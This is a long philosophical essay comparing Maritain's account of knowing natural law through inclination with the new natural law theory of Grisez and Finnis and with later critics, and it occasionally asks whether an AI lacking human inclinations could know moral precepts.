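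Maritain thought that people with incompatible theories hold compatible moral convictions because their moral knowledge does not come from the theories. In his view, it grows independently of philosophical systems, almost as a plant does, and the systems come afterwards to explain it. A Catholic and a communist can both know that torture is wrong while each believes that the other's explanation is false. Maritain therefore hoped for agreement on how to act, though he did not think that all the explanations were equally good. *Jacques Maritain and Natural Law* quotes his statement that the philosophical foundation of human rights is natural law.

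The agreement supports his theory, but not very strongly. Delegates can also agree because the wording is vague, because they have just lived through the same war, or because a refusal would embarrass their governments. People who reason from different premises also sometimes reach the same conclusion. And a list of rights is not an obvious example of knowledge without concepts, since the delegates must have argued over the concepts at length. Maritain can claim at most that their arguments depended on convictions they already had.

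Historians differ about how much Maritain contributed to the Declaration. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy credits him with significant influence on it and says members of the drafting committee read some of his work in advance. *Una introducción a la relación entre Jacques Maritain y algunos redactores nucleares* (2018) calls his role in the drafting marginal and focuses on his encounters with the main drafters. Both may be correct, and his argument about agreement does not depend on how much he contributed.

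### Which inclinations count

People have many inclinations that often conflict. A son who stands to inherit a farm is attached to his father, but he may also resent him and want the land. Maritain's theory requires the attachment to count as an essential inclination and the resentment not to. The son cannot tell which is essential just by noticing which is stronger, so the distinction needs another basis.

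Whole societies can have the same problem. Hanink mentions two sources of damage to people's inclinations, original sin and unjust social institutions. A man who grew up among slave-owners may feel at ease owning people and be revolted by the thought of eating with them. If he consults his inclinations, slavery will seem fitting to him. This might feel no different to him from the brave man's sense of what courage requires.

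Maritain knows that inclinations can be warped, and he appeals to history to tell the genuine ones from the rest. In the lectures he says the genuine inclinations are those that have gradually led reason to the rules humanity has recognized most definitely and most generally, starting with the oldest communities. The blogger calls this test amorphous and suspects Maritain of treating the voice of the people as the voice of natural law.

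The test also looks circular. It identifies the essential inclinations as those that led to the most widely recognized precepts, which assumes that these precepts belong to natural law. But the essential inclinations are supposed to be the basis for deciding which precepts belong to it.

Slavery is an awkward case for Maritain because so many ancient societies accepted and regulated it. He must either accept the inclination to dominate outsiders as a guide to natural law or exclude it on some ground other than its age and generality. The rights of man present the opposite difficulty. By his own account, people recognized them late, so a search for the oldest and most general rules would have missed them. He could reply that the rights grew out of an old scheme, such as the special seriousness of taking a human life. But defenders of slavery could also trace it to an old scheme, perhaps the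 need for fixed rules of living together, so he would still have to say which developments of these schemes are legitimate.

Maritain's best defence is that human nature makes an inclination essential, while history only supplies evidence that it is. Ordinary people do not need to confirm that an inclination is essential before they can know something through it, just as they recognize faces without knowing how they do it. So the circularity need not prevent a son from knowing that he must not kill his father.

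However, this defence does not help settle a dispute between two people with opposite inclinations. The Stanford Encyclopedia lists the criticism that connatural knowledge cannot establish that something is a natural moral law. An inquirer could try to establish this through a philosophical study of human nature, and Maritain does give philosophers the job of removing distortions from people's moral rules. But then the inquirer is using reason to decide which inclinations to trust, which makes it harder to maintain that human reason has no part in making the law known.

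### Replies from Green, Hanink and Simon

Green, in *It Takes One to Know One*, asks how knowledge through connaturality differs from prejudice. She recalls a *New Yorker* cartoon in which a judge acquits a man with the same build, moustache and suit as his own. The judge has an affinity with the man but no knowledge of the case. She also considers a con artist who can spot a good victim at a glance. He acquired this ability by practice, much as virtuous people acquire their virtues.

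She answers that connatural knowledge depends on a *habitus*, a settled disposition that a person forms by acting deliberately for some end over a long time. The honest person can recognize a dishonest offer quickly after many earlier occasions when he had to think. Prejudice, as she understands it, lacks this preparation. She adds that the con artist's disposition is less stable than real practical wisdom, which the other virtues support.

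This distinguishes the virtuous person from the judge in the cartoon, but less clearly from a thoughtful slave-owner, who may also have deliberated for years and become very consistent. Green concedes that people can choose the wrong means to happiness, so their connaturality with a supposed good may be "radically defective" and still determine what they do. Her answer also applies only to acquired dispositions. Nobody forms the natural inclinations by deliberate action, so careful earlier judgements cannot make them trustworthy.

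On the natural inclinations themselves, Hanink replies that original sin has left the roots of human nature intact and that grace can heal what grows from them. He quotes Maritain's view that sin weakened the development of people's natural ordering towards virtue but not its root. He also argues that people can see past unjust institutions. He cites the theologian John Henry Newman, who contrasted opinions people hold out of habit, such as the politics they were brought up in, with the assent they give to realities they have encountered. He also follows the philosopher Dietrich von Hildebrand, who believed that some realities impose themselves on an attentive intellect.

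Hanink's example is an advertisement that showed an unborn child's face on an ultrasound scan. He thinks it could lead believers and unbelievers alike to question what their society has taught them about abortion. But people on both sides of the debate have seen such pictures and still disagree. His reply also changes the theory, because if insight corrects people's inclinations, it cannot depend entirely on them, and the intellect has some access to the good that does not come through them.

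Yves Simon (1903–1961), a French philosopher who taught at Notre Dame and Chicago, was Maritain's student and, according to McInerny, defended him on crucial occasions. Simon agrees that people know natural law first by inclination. The North American Anglican's *Putting Natural Law in Its Place* quotes him as adding that they can also know it rationally, and that this rational knowledge is desirable.

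*Something More Than Pure Reason* (2010), another Lex Christianorum post, summarizes how Simon relates two ways of reaching a moral judgement. In the "way of cognition", people trace a judgement back step by step to an axiom or a fact of experience, which can take centuries. In the "way of inclination", they judge without such a chain, often because none is available yet. They can know some things both ways, such as that cheating on a contract is wrong. Where the way of cognition is available, it has a certain precedence, and sound inclination never contradicts it.

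This gives Simon a better answer to the selection problem than Maritain has. If someone has demonstrated a precept, an inclination that conflicts with it must be unsound, however many societies have shared the inclination. This check works only for precepts that have been demonstrated. For everything else, the post recommends the guidance of wise people, which raises the question of how to recognize them.

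Simon also believed that the check had become unavoidable. For long periods people agreed without argument that infanticide, for example, was evil, because they shared the same inclinations. Since the nineteenth century more and more people have wanted to know why, and Simon thought that the days of relying on inclination alone were "gone forever". He did not expect arguments to restore the old agreement, since people are often certain that an act is wrong but unable to show it. He was much gloomier than Maritain, who was confident of moral progress. But people can stop agreeing without losing knowledge. Simon's examples include the prohibition of homosexuality, which many people now consider a prejudice. If they are right, people exposed a mistake in their shared inclinations by asking for reasons.

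He held, in a passage Green quotes, that the final judgement about what to do here and now has no logical connection with rational premises, so one person cannot strictly communicate it to another. General precepts are different. According to The North American Anglican, Simon held that whatever philosophers can demonstrate, they can in principle communicate without limit. He was thinking of human listeners, but if he is right about demonstration, a listener without human inclinations could also follow the proof of a precept, provided that it could reason and the proof did not depend on a premise that only inclination makes evident.

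## The new natural lawyers and their critics from 1965

Yves Simon thought that people could reach a moral precept either by inclination or by following a proof. Germain Grisez, an American philosopher, argued that the most basic precepts need neither, because anyone with some experience of life simply understands them. He attributed this view to Aquinas. Grisez (1965), in *The First Principle of Practical Reason*, commented closely on Aquinas's article on whether natural law contains one precept or many, and concluded that many of Aquinas's supporters and critics had misread it. John Finnis, a legal philosopher, based a theory of ethics and law on this reading in *Natural Law and Natural Rights* (1980). Finnis and Grisez, working with Joseph Boyle and others, changed what Thomists argued about. Maritain had tried to explain how inclination guides judgement, but after 1980 the main question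 was whether people must know facts about human nature before they can know what is good for them.

### The view Grisez rejected

Grisez first sketches a theory that he thinks people wrongly attribute to Aquinas. On this theory, people find the command "Do good and avoid evil" in their conscience, as if God had written it there. They learn which kinds of action are good or evil by comparing them with human nature. Stealing, for example, does not fit human nature, so they judge it evil and conclude from the command that they must avoid it. They work out every other precept in the same way.

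Aquinas wrote that good is to be done and pursued, and Grisez attaches great weight to "pursued". People pursue ends, such as life, children and knowledge, and an end can be good even when the act that secures it is not. A man who steals a stranger's medicine to save his brother may act wrongly, but his brother's life is still a good. So "good" in the first principle covers everything humanly worth having, including moral goodness. The principle therefore applies to bad people too. By itself, it requires only an intelligible purpose, which the thief has.

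Grisez also denies that the other precepts are conclusions. Aquinas compares the precepts of natural law, in the plural, to the first principles of demonstration and calls both self-evident. This seems to support Grisez, because the comparison would be a strange way to begin an argument that there are many precepts if Aquinas had thought only one was self-evident.

Grisez's example of a self-evident truth is "rust is an oxide". Nobody learns this by analysing the word "rust", so it differs from "stealing is wrong", which is true by definition when "stealing" just means taking something unjustly. A child who knows only that rust forms on metal understands part of what rust is, and people can likewise understand a practical principle more or less fully, depending on their experience. The example is awkward, since chemists found out what rust is by experiment and by reasoning from the results.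 But it shows that Grisez doesn't expect his self-evident principles to be obvious to someone who has only learned to use the words.

### From curiosity to the good of knowledge

Grisez holds that theoretical reason has to conform to the facts, while practical reason directs people to make real something that is so far only possible. Someone counting the chairs in a room must make her belief fit the room. If she decides that the room needs more chairs, she has to change the room to fit her judgement. Practical reason therefore needs starting points that direct action, and these pick out the basic goods. Tollefsen lists the goods in *The New Natural Law Theory* as life and health, knowledge and the experience of beauty, skilful work and play, friendship, marriage, harmony with God, and a person's inner harmony, in which her feelings and conduct agree with what she judges and chooses.

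Finnis's standard example is knowledge. Suppose a small girl asks why the moon seems to follow the car. An answer that makes sense pleases her, and she is disappointed when her father says he doesn't know. She asks about other things, and at some point she understands that the answers are all cases of finding out, which is possible in general and not just about the moon. She also comes to understand that finding out is worthwhile, and that she or anyone else is better off knowing than being ignorant. *Aquinas’ Moral, Political, and Legal Philosophy*, Finnis's entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, distinguishes her insight that finding out is possible from her insight that it is a good, and so something to be pursued, though the two often come almost together.

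Finnis denies that the girl infers the value of knowledge from her curiosity. *The Principles of Natural Law* (McInerny 1980), an early critical study of the theory, quotes his statement that a person grasps this value by "a simple act of non-inferential understanding". On this view, nobody concludes that knowledge is good from the fact that human beings are inclined to find things out. That would be a poor argument, because the girl may also be inclined to pull her brother's hair, and the same reasoning would make that a good.

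In *Natural Law and Natural Rights*, Finnis argues that a sceptic who says knowledge isn't really worth having, and that people merely happen to like it, defeats her own claim. If she means it as a serious contribution to a discussion, she must think it worth saying because it is true, and that her listeners would be better off believing the truth about it. She therefore relies on the value of truth in denying it. Her claim conflicts with her act of asserting it, though it is not a contradiction in terms, as when someone says aloud that he is not speaking. Finnis offers this as a defence of the principle that knowledge is worth having, not as a proof, since he thinks a self-evident principle neither needs a proof nor can have one.

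The argument works against the serious sceptic, but it establishes less than Finnis needs. The sceptic might care about the truth of this one question because false beliefs about knowledge have made her waste years in libraries. She then values one piece of knowledge as a means to a better life, and can consistently deny that knowledge is good for its own sake. The argument also does not extend to most of the other goods, since someone can deny that play or friendship is worthwhile without playing or making a friend. And it applies only to someone who really asserts something, so a language model that produced the sentence "knowledge is not worth having" would refute itself only if it was making a sincere claim. Whether such systems make sincere claims is part of the dispute about them. Finnis does not draw this last inference about language models.

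The list of goods has also changed. McInerny reports that Finnis listed seven in 1980: life, knowledge, play, aesthetic experience, sociability, practical reasonableness and religion. Marriage was not a separate item, but Tollefsen says that the new natural lawyers came to treat it as a basic good distinct from life and friendship, and that they derive much of their sexual ethics from it. It seems odd that philosophers who had thought hard about self-evident goods for years could miss one. Finnis can answer that a principle may be self-evident only to people with enough experience and understanding of its subject, as Aquinas allowed. This answer is consistent, but it makes self-evidence much less useful in an argument, because each side can say that the other has not yet understood.

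### How goods lead to moral precepts

A person can grasp the basic goods without knowing what is morally right. A student who sees that knowledge and friendship are both worthwhile still has to decide whether to revise for an examination or visit a friend in hospital. As Tollefsen explains, the new natural lawyers hold that moral questions arise when people choose among goods. In 1983 Grisez proposed, as a first principle of morality, that people should choose only what is compatible with willing the fulfilment of all human beings in all the basic goods. One of the more specific rules that follow from this principle forbids intentionally destroying an instance of a basic good, whether out of hostility or for the sake of some other good.

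On this account, the son who stands to inherit his father's farm understands that life is a good, for his father as much as for himself, and that he may not destroy one person's good to obtain a benefit. From this it follows that he must not kill his father. He need not go through the steps consciously, but these reasons support his judgement from the start, and a philosopher who states them later is stating the son's own grounds. For Maritain, the philosopher would be adding grounds that the son never had.

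McInerny finds it strange to call the first principles of natural law "pre-moral", and he points out that Aquinas groups them with the moral precepts. In his encyclopedia entry, Finnis calls the principles "only incipiently moral" but admits that Aquinas sometimes writes as McInerny describes. McInerny says the terminology matters little. The substantive difficulty is deriving definite prohibitions from the goods. Finnis concedes that Aquinas never gives an example of this kind of deduction, so Finnis and Grisez had to construct their own.

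### What the inclinations contribute

Inclinations still have a role in this theory. Grisez distinguishes human nature, the tendencies that arise from it, and the precepts that reason forms about the objects of those tendencies. He says that only the precepts are natural law, but the tendencies point towards possible ends. He argues that teachers can interest a child in geometry only because the child is already curious, and that an infant learns to feel guilty when his mother frowns because he already wants to please her. If practical reason ignored experience, it would have nothing to direct people towards, because people cannot act for something unless at least one of their inclinations gives them some affinity for it.

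The inclinations are not premises, however. Grisez notes that people can think about their tendencies in a purely theoretical way. A psychologist might observe that she spends more time on puzzles than most people and that solving one satisfies her. These facts don't yet direct her to do anything. When she asks what to do with a free afternoon, she considers the same experience practically, and solving a puzzle becomes a possible purpose. Grisez insists that reason adopts the ends of the inclinations because it can see them as ends, not merely because nature supplies them.

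Maritain holds that people know the goods through inclination. Finnis instead gives the goods priority over the inclinations in explaining moral knowledge. On his view, an inclination matters to practical reason because its object is desirable, and the object is desirable because it would make anyone's life more complete. He adds that some common inclinations have no intelligible good as their object. So he can tell the slave-owner that his revulsion at eating with slaves is no guide, since it does not help him understand any good. This is a clearer answer than Maritain's appeal to the oldest and most general rules, but it depends on people agreeing about which objects are intelligible goods. A slave-owner might claim to see that mastery over others is worth having for its own sake, just as plainly as Finnis sees that friendship is. Finnis could try to show that the man really wants security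 or admiration, but he could not prove to him that his supposed insight was false.

Finnis's account also uses the word "inclination" for two things. The girl's urge to ask questions comes before she understands that knowledge is good, and it gives her something to understand. A reasonable desire for knowledge comes afterwards, because Finnis agrees with Aquinas that the will responds to what the intellect has understood. When Finnis says that desirability explains inclination, he must mean the later desire. The earlier urge is more like Aquinas's natural inclination, except that Grisez writes of tendencies that "make themselves felt", whereas Matchulat holds that a natural inclination in Aquinas need not be felt.

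On Grisez's account, reason works on tendencies that appear in experience, so a system could not know the basic goods merely by tending towards some result, as fire tends to rise. But the inclinations supply only the material for insight into those goods. If something else could supply the same material, a sufficiently intelligent knower might grasp the basic goods without having the inclinations itself. Neither Grisez nor Finnis draws this conclusion, and whether text could supply the material is a further question. Even if it could, such a knower might grasp that friendship is good for human beings and still have no reason to seek friends of its own.

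### What Grisez says about Maritain

Grisez criticizes Maritain by name in two footnotes to the 1965 article. In the longer one he rejects Maritain's claim that people know natural law by inclination, without concepts. "For Aquinas, there is no nonconceptual intellectual knowledge," he writes, citing Aquinas's *De veritate* (On Truth). He adds that Aquinas treats the precepts of natural law as self-evident principles of practical reason, which rules out Maritain's explanation of how people know them. He also thinks Maritain misled other philosophers, including Kai Nielsen, who had attacked knowledge by inclination as obscure and thought he was attacking Aquinas.

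The charge about concepts is serious, but its force depends on what Maritain meant. The son who judges that he must not kill his father has the concepts of a father and of killing. If Maritain meant that the son's intellect uses no concepts, Grisez is right, and the theory is hard even to state. More plausibly, he meant that the son's judgement does not rest on a conceptual reason. Grisez would still disagree, but the quotation from *De veritate* would no longer settle the matter.

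Grisez further objects that Maritain makes natural law an object for people to discover gradually. In Aquinas, he says, the precepts that reason forms are themselves the natural law, so they cannot be "unknown but waiting in hiding". This is only partly fair to Maritain, who agreed that natural law has the force of law only as far as people know it. Elsewhere in the same article, Grisez himself says that some objectively self-evident precepts, such as that God should be loved above all, are unknown to some people. He could reply that these precepts exist in the minds of those who know them, but other people can still discover them later, which is close to the gradual discovery he objects to.

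The other footnote concerns the first principle, which Maritain also considered self-evident. Grisez complains that Maritain treats it as a theoretical truth about all good and all action, and only secondarily as a principle for human choices. Grisez holds that knowing the principle means directing action by it. He thinks several other Thomists, including some he usually trusts, make the same mistake as Maritain.

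These criticisms stem from a disagreement about how much human reason contributes to knowledge of natural law. Maritain held that one principle is self-evident, that inclination supplies the rest, and that human reason receives the law from God's reason without helping to make it known. Grisez holds that there are many self-evident principles and that human reason forms all of them itself. He accepts that natural law is a share in God's eternal law, but argues that people share in it by directing their own lives. He also thinks that someone can know the basic principles, except those that concern God, without knowing anything about God. His theory is therefore easier for an unbeliever to accept than Maritain's, which needed God to guarantee the inclinations.

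Finnis comes closer to Maritain in a passage of *Natural Law and Natural Rights* where he says that practical reasoning starts from experiencing one's nature "from the inside", in the form of one's inclinations, and not from studying human nature as an anthropologist would. Maritain too denied that people first identify an inclination and then argue from it. They differ over what happens after the insight. On Finnis's account, a historian who has grown thoroughly bored with history can still understand that knowledge of the past is worth having, because she now has the general concept of a good and no longer depends on her curiosity. Maritain would have to say that her judgement still follows some inclination that her boredom has not removed. It is hard to see how observation could settle which of them is right.

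### From facts about human nature to "ought"

David Hume complained that writers on morals move from statements about what is so to statements about what ought to be so, without explaining how the second follow from the first. Paterson, in *Aquinas, Finnis and Non-naturalism*, illustrates the problem with someone who reasons, "My essence tells me to pursue X, so I ought to pursue X." The conclusion follows only if he adds that he ought to pursue whatever his essence tells him to. That premise already contains an "ought", so the facts about his essence do not establish the conclusion by themselves. Finnis thinks that many Thomists overlook this and that Aquinas never made the mistake.

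McInerny, a Thomist philosopher, calls it "over-fastidiousness" to worry about deriving precepts from facts. His example is someone who says that Joe weighs two hundred and fifty pounds and therefore ought to go on a diet. The speaker assumes that being overweight is unhealthy, which seems to be both a fact and a reason to act. McInerny says the same of "Knowledge is good for man", which is true of human beings and is the basis for the precept to pursue knowledge. He also objects that Aquinas never regarded knowledge of the world as irrelevant to practical reason. Aquinas allowed thinking to be more or less practical, so even a plain statement about a house is slightly practical, because people can build houses.

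Finnis and Grisez (1981), in *The Basic Principles of Natural Law*, replied that McInerny had misunderstood their theory, had assumed his own reading of Aquinas in judging theirs, and had mixed philosophical with historical criticism. They had a point about the misunderstanding, since Grisez had said plainly in 1965 that practical knowledge depends on experience. Grisez also accepts some steps from "is" to "ought". In *A Critique of Russell Hittinger's Book*, he allows people to infer that an act ought to be done from the fact that an honest person would do it, because the description "honest" already includes a moral standard. But he denies that purely theoretical premises can yield a practical conclusion.

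Hume's point is correct, but it doesn't refute McInerny. A Thomist can start from the first principle, that good is to be pursued, add that knowledge is good for human beings, and conclude that knowledge is to be pursued. This argument is valid, and one of its premises already directs action. The two sides disagree about how people know the other premise, that knowledge is good for human beings. McInerny says that good things complete or perfect the person who seeks them. He does not explain how someone could recognize that a change, such as learning to read, completes her without first judging it to be good. Grisez and Finnis do not show that the girl's insight is free of any rapid, unspoken inference about what completes her. They report that people do not reason this way, but introspection is weak evidence about what the mind does quickly.

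If McInerny is right, a non-human knower seems better placed to know natural law. Any being that can study the facts about what completes human beings could draw the conclusions without special insight, even if it is not human itself. This is an inference from McInerny's view, since he was not writing about such knowers.

### Veatch and the order of knowing

Henry Veatch, an American Aristotelian philosopher, objected that Grisez and Finnis had separated ethics from nature. Paterson counts him, with McInerny and Russell Hittinger, among the Thomists who derive moral standards from knowledge of what human beings essentially are. Veatch thought that the supposed gap between facts and values depends on a modern picture of nature as inert fact. In Aristotle's picture, an acorn is already on the way to becoming an oak, and knowing what an acorn is includes knowing what would complete it. In this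 view, human nature is also directed towards its own completion, so a true account of it includes what is good for human beings.

Grisez accepts more of this picture than the objection suggests. He compares a thing's direction towards its end with the solubility of sugar held over hot coffee. Solubility is a real feature of the sugar before anyone stirs it in, and not just a prediction. But nobody has a reason to dissolve the sugar merely because it is soluble. Veatch can answer that dissolving does not complete sugar as growing completes an acorn. Even so, a person who knows what would complete an acorn may reasonably feed it to a pig. To turn such knowledge into a directive, Veatch needs to explain why a person's own completion gives her a reason to act when an acorn's does not. If he answers that her completion is good for her and that she can see this, he is attributing to her the practical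 insight that Finnis describes.

In his encyclopedia entry, Finnis answers the wider charge by distinguishing how things depend on each other from how people come to know them. He fully accepts that if human beings had a different nature, different things would be good for them. But it doesn't follow that people must know their nature before they can know what is good for them. He appeals to a rule Aquinas uses throughout his works, that one understands a thing's nature by understanding its capacities, its capacities by understanding its acts, and its acts by understanding their objects. The objects of human action are goods such as knowledge and friendship, so people must understand these goods before they can understand human nature adequately.

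This is Finnis's best argument against his critics, but it proves too little. A zoologist learns what a dog is by watching what it does and working out what its activities are for. She follows Aquinas's rule, yet she never has to grasp the dog's goods as directions for her own conduct. Someone could apparently study human beings in the same way. The rule requires people to know the objects of human action before they know human nature, but Finnis needs a separate argument to show that this knowledge must be practical.

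Paterson, who considers Finnis wrong about Aquinas but right about ethics, argues that Finnis accepts that speculative and practical reason are one intellect in two uses but treats them almost as two minds. Finnis also tends to equate speculative knowledge with systematic science. This makes the claim that speculative knowledge comes first sound absurd, because people can learn that friendship is good without studying metaphysics. But speculative reason also grasps ordinary facts, and a child knows many of these before she knows any practical principle.

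Finnis seems to concede some of this. He writes that people can grasp the basic goods only because they already have a partial understanding of human nature, which comes with understanding what causes what and what is possible. In his example, the girl understands that knowledge is possible before she understands that it is good, and the first insight looks theoretical. So both sides accept that some factual knowledge comes first. The critics still need to show that the judgement of value follows from this knowledge, which Steven Jensen later tried to do. Finnis has to explain what the second insight adds, if it is neither a further fact nor simply a favourable reaction.

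### Ranking the goods

McInerny also objected to Finnis's claim that no basic good is objectively higher than the others. Finnis thinks a surgeon may reasonably organize her life around saving lives and a scholar around knowledge, and that neither has chosen the better good. He sets aside Aquinas's ordering of the inclinations as speculative and irrelevant to ethics. McInerny replies that both Aristotle and Aquinas put contemplation highest. He adds that ranking the goods need not reduce the lower ones to mere means to the higher ones, or make it permissible to attack them.

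Grisez later explained that he does accept some rankings, such as placing pleasant sensations below goods that people can understand as fulfilling. But he denies that anyone can measure the goods in two particular options against each other. He imagines parents deciding on the evening before Thanksgiving whether to have a leisurely family breakfast or get the children up and dressed for a special church service. Even parents who give religion priority cannot calculate that one morning would contain more good than the other. The example is convincing about such choices, but it doesn't show that no good is higher in general. McInerny reports that Aquinas ranked the goods, but McInerny doesn't show that the ranking must come from a theory of human nature. Someone might just as well see directly that understanding the universe is a greater good than playing cards.

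### Hittinger's demand

Hittinger made the most general form of the complaint in *A Critique of the New Natural Law Theory* (1987). He wrote that a theory of natural law "must show how nature is normative", and he thought Grisez and Finnis had not done so. In his view, they had tried to recover natural law without the philosophy of nature it depends on, which made their theory inconsistent. For example, he could not see why Grisez consulted anthropological surveys to identify the basic goods if those goods are self-evident.

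Grisez answered that Hittinger had confused the goods with the inclinations that point to them. In his view, surveys of what people everywhere seek can help a philosopher draw up a complete list of goods and defend it against doubters, but no one first learns from them that friendship is good. This answers the charge of inconsistency, but Grisez must still rely on theoretical evidence to persuade someone who does not share an insight, and in a public argument that evidence may make up most of his case.

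Grisez rejected the general demand outright. He thought Hittinger wanted proof that nature, as theoretical philosophy describes it, determines what people should do, and that no such proof is possible because theoretical premises cannot yield a practical conclusion. He also complained that Hittinger assumed the demand was legitimate without arguing for it. Going by the passages Grisez quotes, the complaint seems fair. In *Practical Principles, Moral Truth, and Ultimate Ends*, Finnis, Grisez and Boyle (1987) restated the disputed parts of the theory for Thomist critics.

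Hittinger's objection about religion was stronger. The theory counts harmony with God among the basic goods that practical reason grasps directly. But it seems that someone must first believe in God, or at least some higher power, before seeing any point in harmony with it, and whether there is one is a theoretical question. Grisez compares religion with health. He argues that just as everyone can understand, without knowing any medicine, that health is worth protecting, everyone can understand that harmony with a "more-than-human source" of reality and value is worth seeking, while philosophers and theologians investigate what that source is.

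The comparison fails at the point Hittinger was pressing. People know from experience that their bodies can be well or ill, so they don't need a theory to know that health exists. But they can reasonably doubt that any more-than-human source exists. An atheist might agree that harmony with such a source would be good if there were one, but this gives him no reason to seek it. Grisez believes that people can know by reason that God exists, and he thinks that nearly every human group has sought harmony with an unseen power. But if the good of religion depends on that reasoning, at least one basic good requires prior theoretical knowledge, which Grisez denied in his general account. Hittinger would still have to show that the same is true of life, knowledge and friendship, whose existence nobody has to prove.

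## Rereadings of Aquinas and Maritain since about 2000

Grisez dealt with Maritain in two footnotes, while Doolan examines the dispute at length in *Maritain, St. Thomas Aquinas, and the First Principles of the Natural Law*. Maritain admitted that Aquinas never says people know natural law through inclination, but claimed that Aquinas meant it. He thought readers had missed this because Aquinas constantly compares practical reason with speculative reason. Doolan answers that Aquinas makes the comparison because he thinks the two work alike, and that Maritain has replaced Aquinas's theory with his own.

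### Doolan's case against Maritain

Maritain held that only one practical principle is self-evident, that people must do good and avoid evil. Doolan finds several such principles in Aquinas. For example, the precept to love one's neighbour is self-evident by nature, and the precept to love God is self-evident through faith. The commandments against killing and stealing are not strictly self-evident, but Aquinas says that anyone can reach them from the first principles with very little thought.

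Doolan next argues that self-evident principles are judgements, and that judgements involve concepts. Aquinas recognizes three acts of the intellect: forming a concept, joining or separating concepts in a judgement, and reasoning from judgements to a conclusion. Doolan argues that none of these matches Maritain's description of an intellect that listens to an inner melody. Grisez had made much the same objection, and Maritain can give both the same reply, that the son who recoils from killing his father has the concepts but no conceptual reason for his judgement. However, if a precept is self-evident, understanding its terms is reason enough to judge it true, so it is unclear what inclination adds.

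Doolan quotes a passage that suggests an answer. Aquinas says people need sense experience to learn what a whole and a part are before they can see that a whole is greater than its part. Perhaps inclination helps people understand friendship as a good in the way sight helps them understand what a part is. The precept would then be self-evident, but people would still depend on inclination to know it. Doolan does not consider this possibility.

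Doolan also thinks that people deduce the more specific precepts, which Maritain denied. In Aquinas's example, a man refrains from parricide because he knows that it is wrong to kill one's father and that this man is his father. Ignorance of either can lead him to kill. The example shows how people apply a precept they already hold, whereas Maritain was trying to explain how they come to hold it. Doolan has better evidence in Aquinas's statement that the specific precepts are, "as it were", conclusions from the general ones. Maritain warned against taking this too literally, and the words "as it were" partly justify his caution.

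Doolan explains moral error as faulty deduction. He suggests that Caesar's Germans knew that stealing is wrong but did not count taking things from other tribes as stealing. Caesar's report supports him, since it concerns robbery outside a tribe's borders. People can correct such mistakes, so Doolan thinks moral knowledge can grow as wise people work out what the first precepts imply. But he denies that the first precepts become clearer over time, because he thinks people fully understand a self-evident principle as soon as they grasp its terms. Grisez also believed in self-evident precepts but disagreed about this. His view seems more plausible, since people who have had friends for forty years may well understand better than a child does why friendship is good.

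Doolan finally reinterprets inclination as reason's natural capacity to form concepts, make judgements and draw conclusions. Human beings receive knowledge in the way that suits a rational creature, much as wax receives a seal in the way that suits wax. On this reading, people are inclined to recognize the precepts of natural law, and nothing outside reason guides them.

Treating an inclination as a readiness to form judgements fits Aquinas's remark that human beings are naturally inclined to act according to reason, but not his list of inclinations, which includes some that human beings share with every substance and others that they share with animals. A stone tends to stay in existence but has no readiness to form judgements. Doolan reports these shared inclinations, then concentrates on the rational ones because animals and stones do not have natural law in the proper sense. But Aquinas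 derives precepts for human beings from the shared inclinations too, and says that the precepts follow the order of the inclinations. That statement would be almost uninformative if an inclination were only a readiness to recognize a precept.

Another objection to Maritain does not depend on Doolan's definition. In the first article of *The Natural Law*, Aquinas says that reason makes natural law, as it makes a proposition. In *The Eternal Law*, he distinguishes two ways in which rational creatures share in God's law, by knowing it and by being inclined to what agrees with it. So having an inclination is not the same as knowing a precept. These passages are a serious problem for Maritain's claim that human reason merely receives the law. They are less of a problem for his claim that inclination guides the intellect, because reason could make the precept under that guidance.

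### More than one way of knowing a precept

In *Connatural Knowledge of the Natural Law*, Nevitt (2023) places Aquinas somewhere between Maritain and Doolan. He concludes that inclination seems to be one possible way of knowing natural law and reason another. This resembles Yves Simon's view that people can know some precepts both ways. It is much weaker than Maritain's theory, which holds that a precept someone has only reasoned out is not natural law for that person. If Nevitt is right, an AI without inclinations would lack one way of knowing the precepts but might still have the other. This inference from his conclusion assumes that the AI can reason and that its reasoning doesn't need a starting point that only inclination can supply.

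Haldane thinks that followers of Aquinas have quarrelled needlessly over matters such as the new natural law theory because they have not seen that people may know the same moral fact in different ways. He describes three kinds of moral knowledge that need no theory. They can overlap, and there may be others.

In rational apprehension, a person understands certain concepts and sees how they are connected. Someone who knows what it is to enslave a stranger for one's own benefit can see that it is unjust. Haldane does not think this is true by definition, but no experiment is needed to confirm it. Phenomenological recognition is felt. A bystander who watches someone deliberately kill an innocent person is horrified, and Haldane takes the horror to be a moral judgement in a non-intellectual form, rather than a result of one. The remaining kind is dispositional orientation, as when a baby seeks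 its mother's breast, a passer-by helps up someone who has fallen, or a nurse closes the eyes of a patient who has died.

Haldane uses Anscombe's work to illustrate all three. Her 1958 essay "Modern Moral Philosophy" discusses a customer who orders potatoes from a grocer, who has them carted to her house and left there. In normal circumstances this amounts to supplying her with potatoes. Once he has also sent a bill, she owes him money, and she is acting unjustly if she refuses to pay. Anscombe used the case to show how one description of the facts supports another. Haldane adds that people learn to see these connections as they learn a language, so they can know that the customer is acting unjustly without knowing any ethical theory or relying on inclination.

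Anscombe relied on inclination when she wrote about human dignity. She thought connaturality was the most important way people know it. She also described as "mystical" the knowledge that one does not put out a dead body for the refuse collectors, though she considered it "as common as humanity". Haldane counts this as felt recognition. It is a good example because most people would be appalled by the suggestion but would struggle to say how doing so would harm the dead person.

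Some of these cases are better examples of knowledge than others. The customer can state what she knows, and someone else can dispute it. The baby cannot be right or wrong about milk in that way, so it seems better to say that it has an inclination from which it may later learn something. Felt recognition is harder to assess, because a slave-owner's disgust at eating with slaves also feels to him like a perception. Haldane mentions that such responses can be lost or suppressed, but gives no method for telling a sound response from a corrupt one.

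Peter Geach suspected that Anscombe's account of connaturality depended on the ancient idea that like is known by like. If that idea were true, an AI could not know human good, because only human beings are human. Haldane, who is not discussing AI, denies that Aquinas held that like is known by like. In Aquinas's theory of knowledge, the intellect receives the forms of other things, and it can receive any of them because it does not already have them as its own nature. A biologist does not need to resemble a frog to know what a frog is. The connatural knowledge that virtuous people have still requires an inclination in the knower, but not a likeness to the thing known.

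### Three readings of one sentence

Matchulat examines Aquinas's statement that reason naturally apprehends as good everything to which human beings are naturally inclined, and distinguishes three ways of understanding it. Suppose a medieval peasant marries into another village and judges it good to live on friendly terms with her new neighbours.

On the anthropological reading, a person first knows that human nature includes certain powers and inclinations, among them an inclination to live in society. She concludes that living in society is good for human beings, herself included. On the introspective reading, she notices that she is drawn to company and takes this as a sign that company is good. Matchulat defends a third reading, which he calls the epistemic directive interpretation. On this reading, her inclination causes her to see company as good without her noticing the inclination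 or reasoning from human nature.

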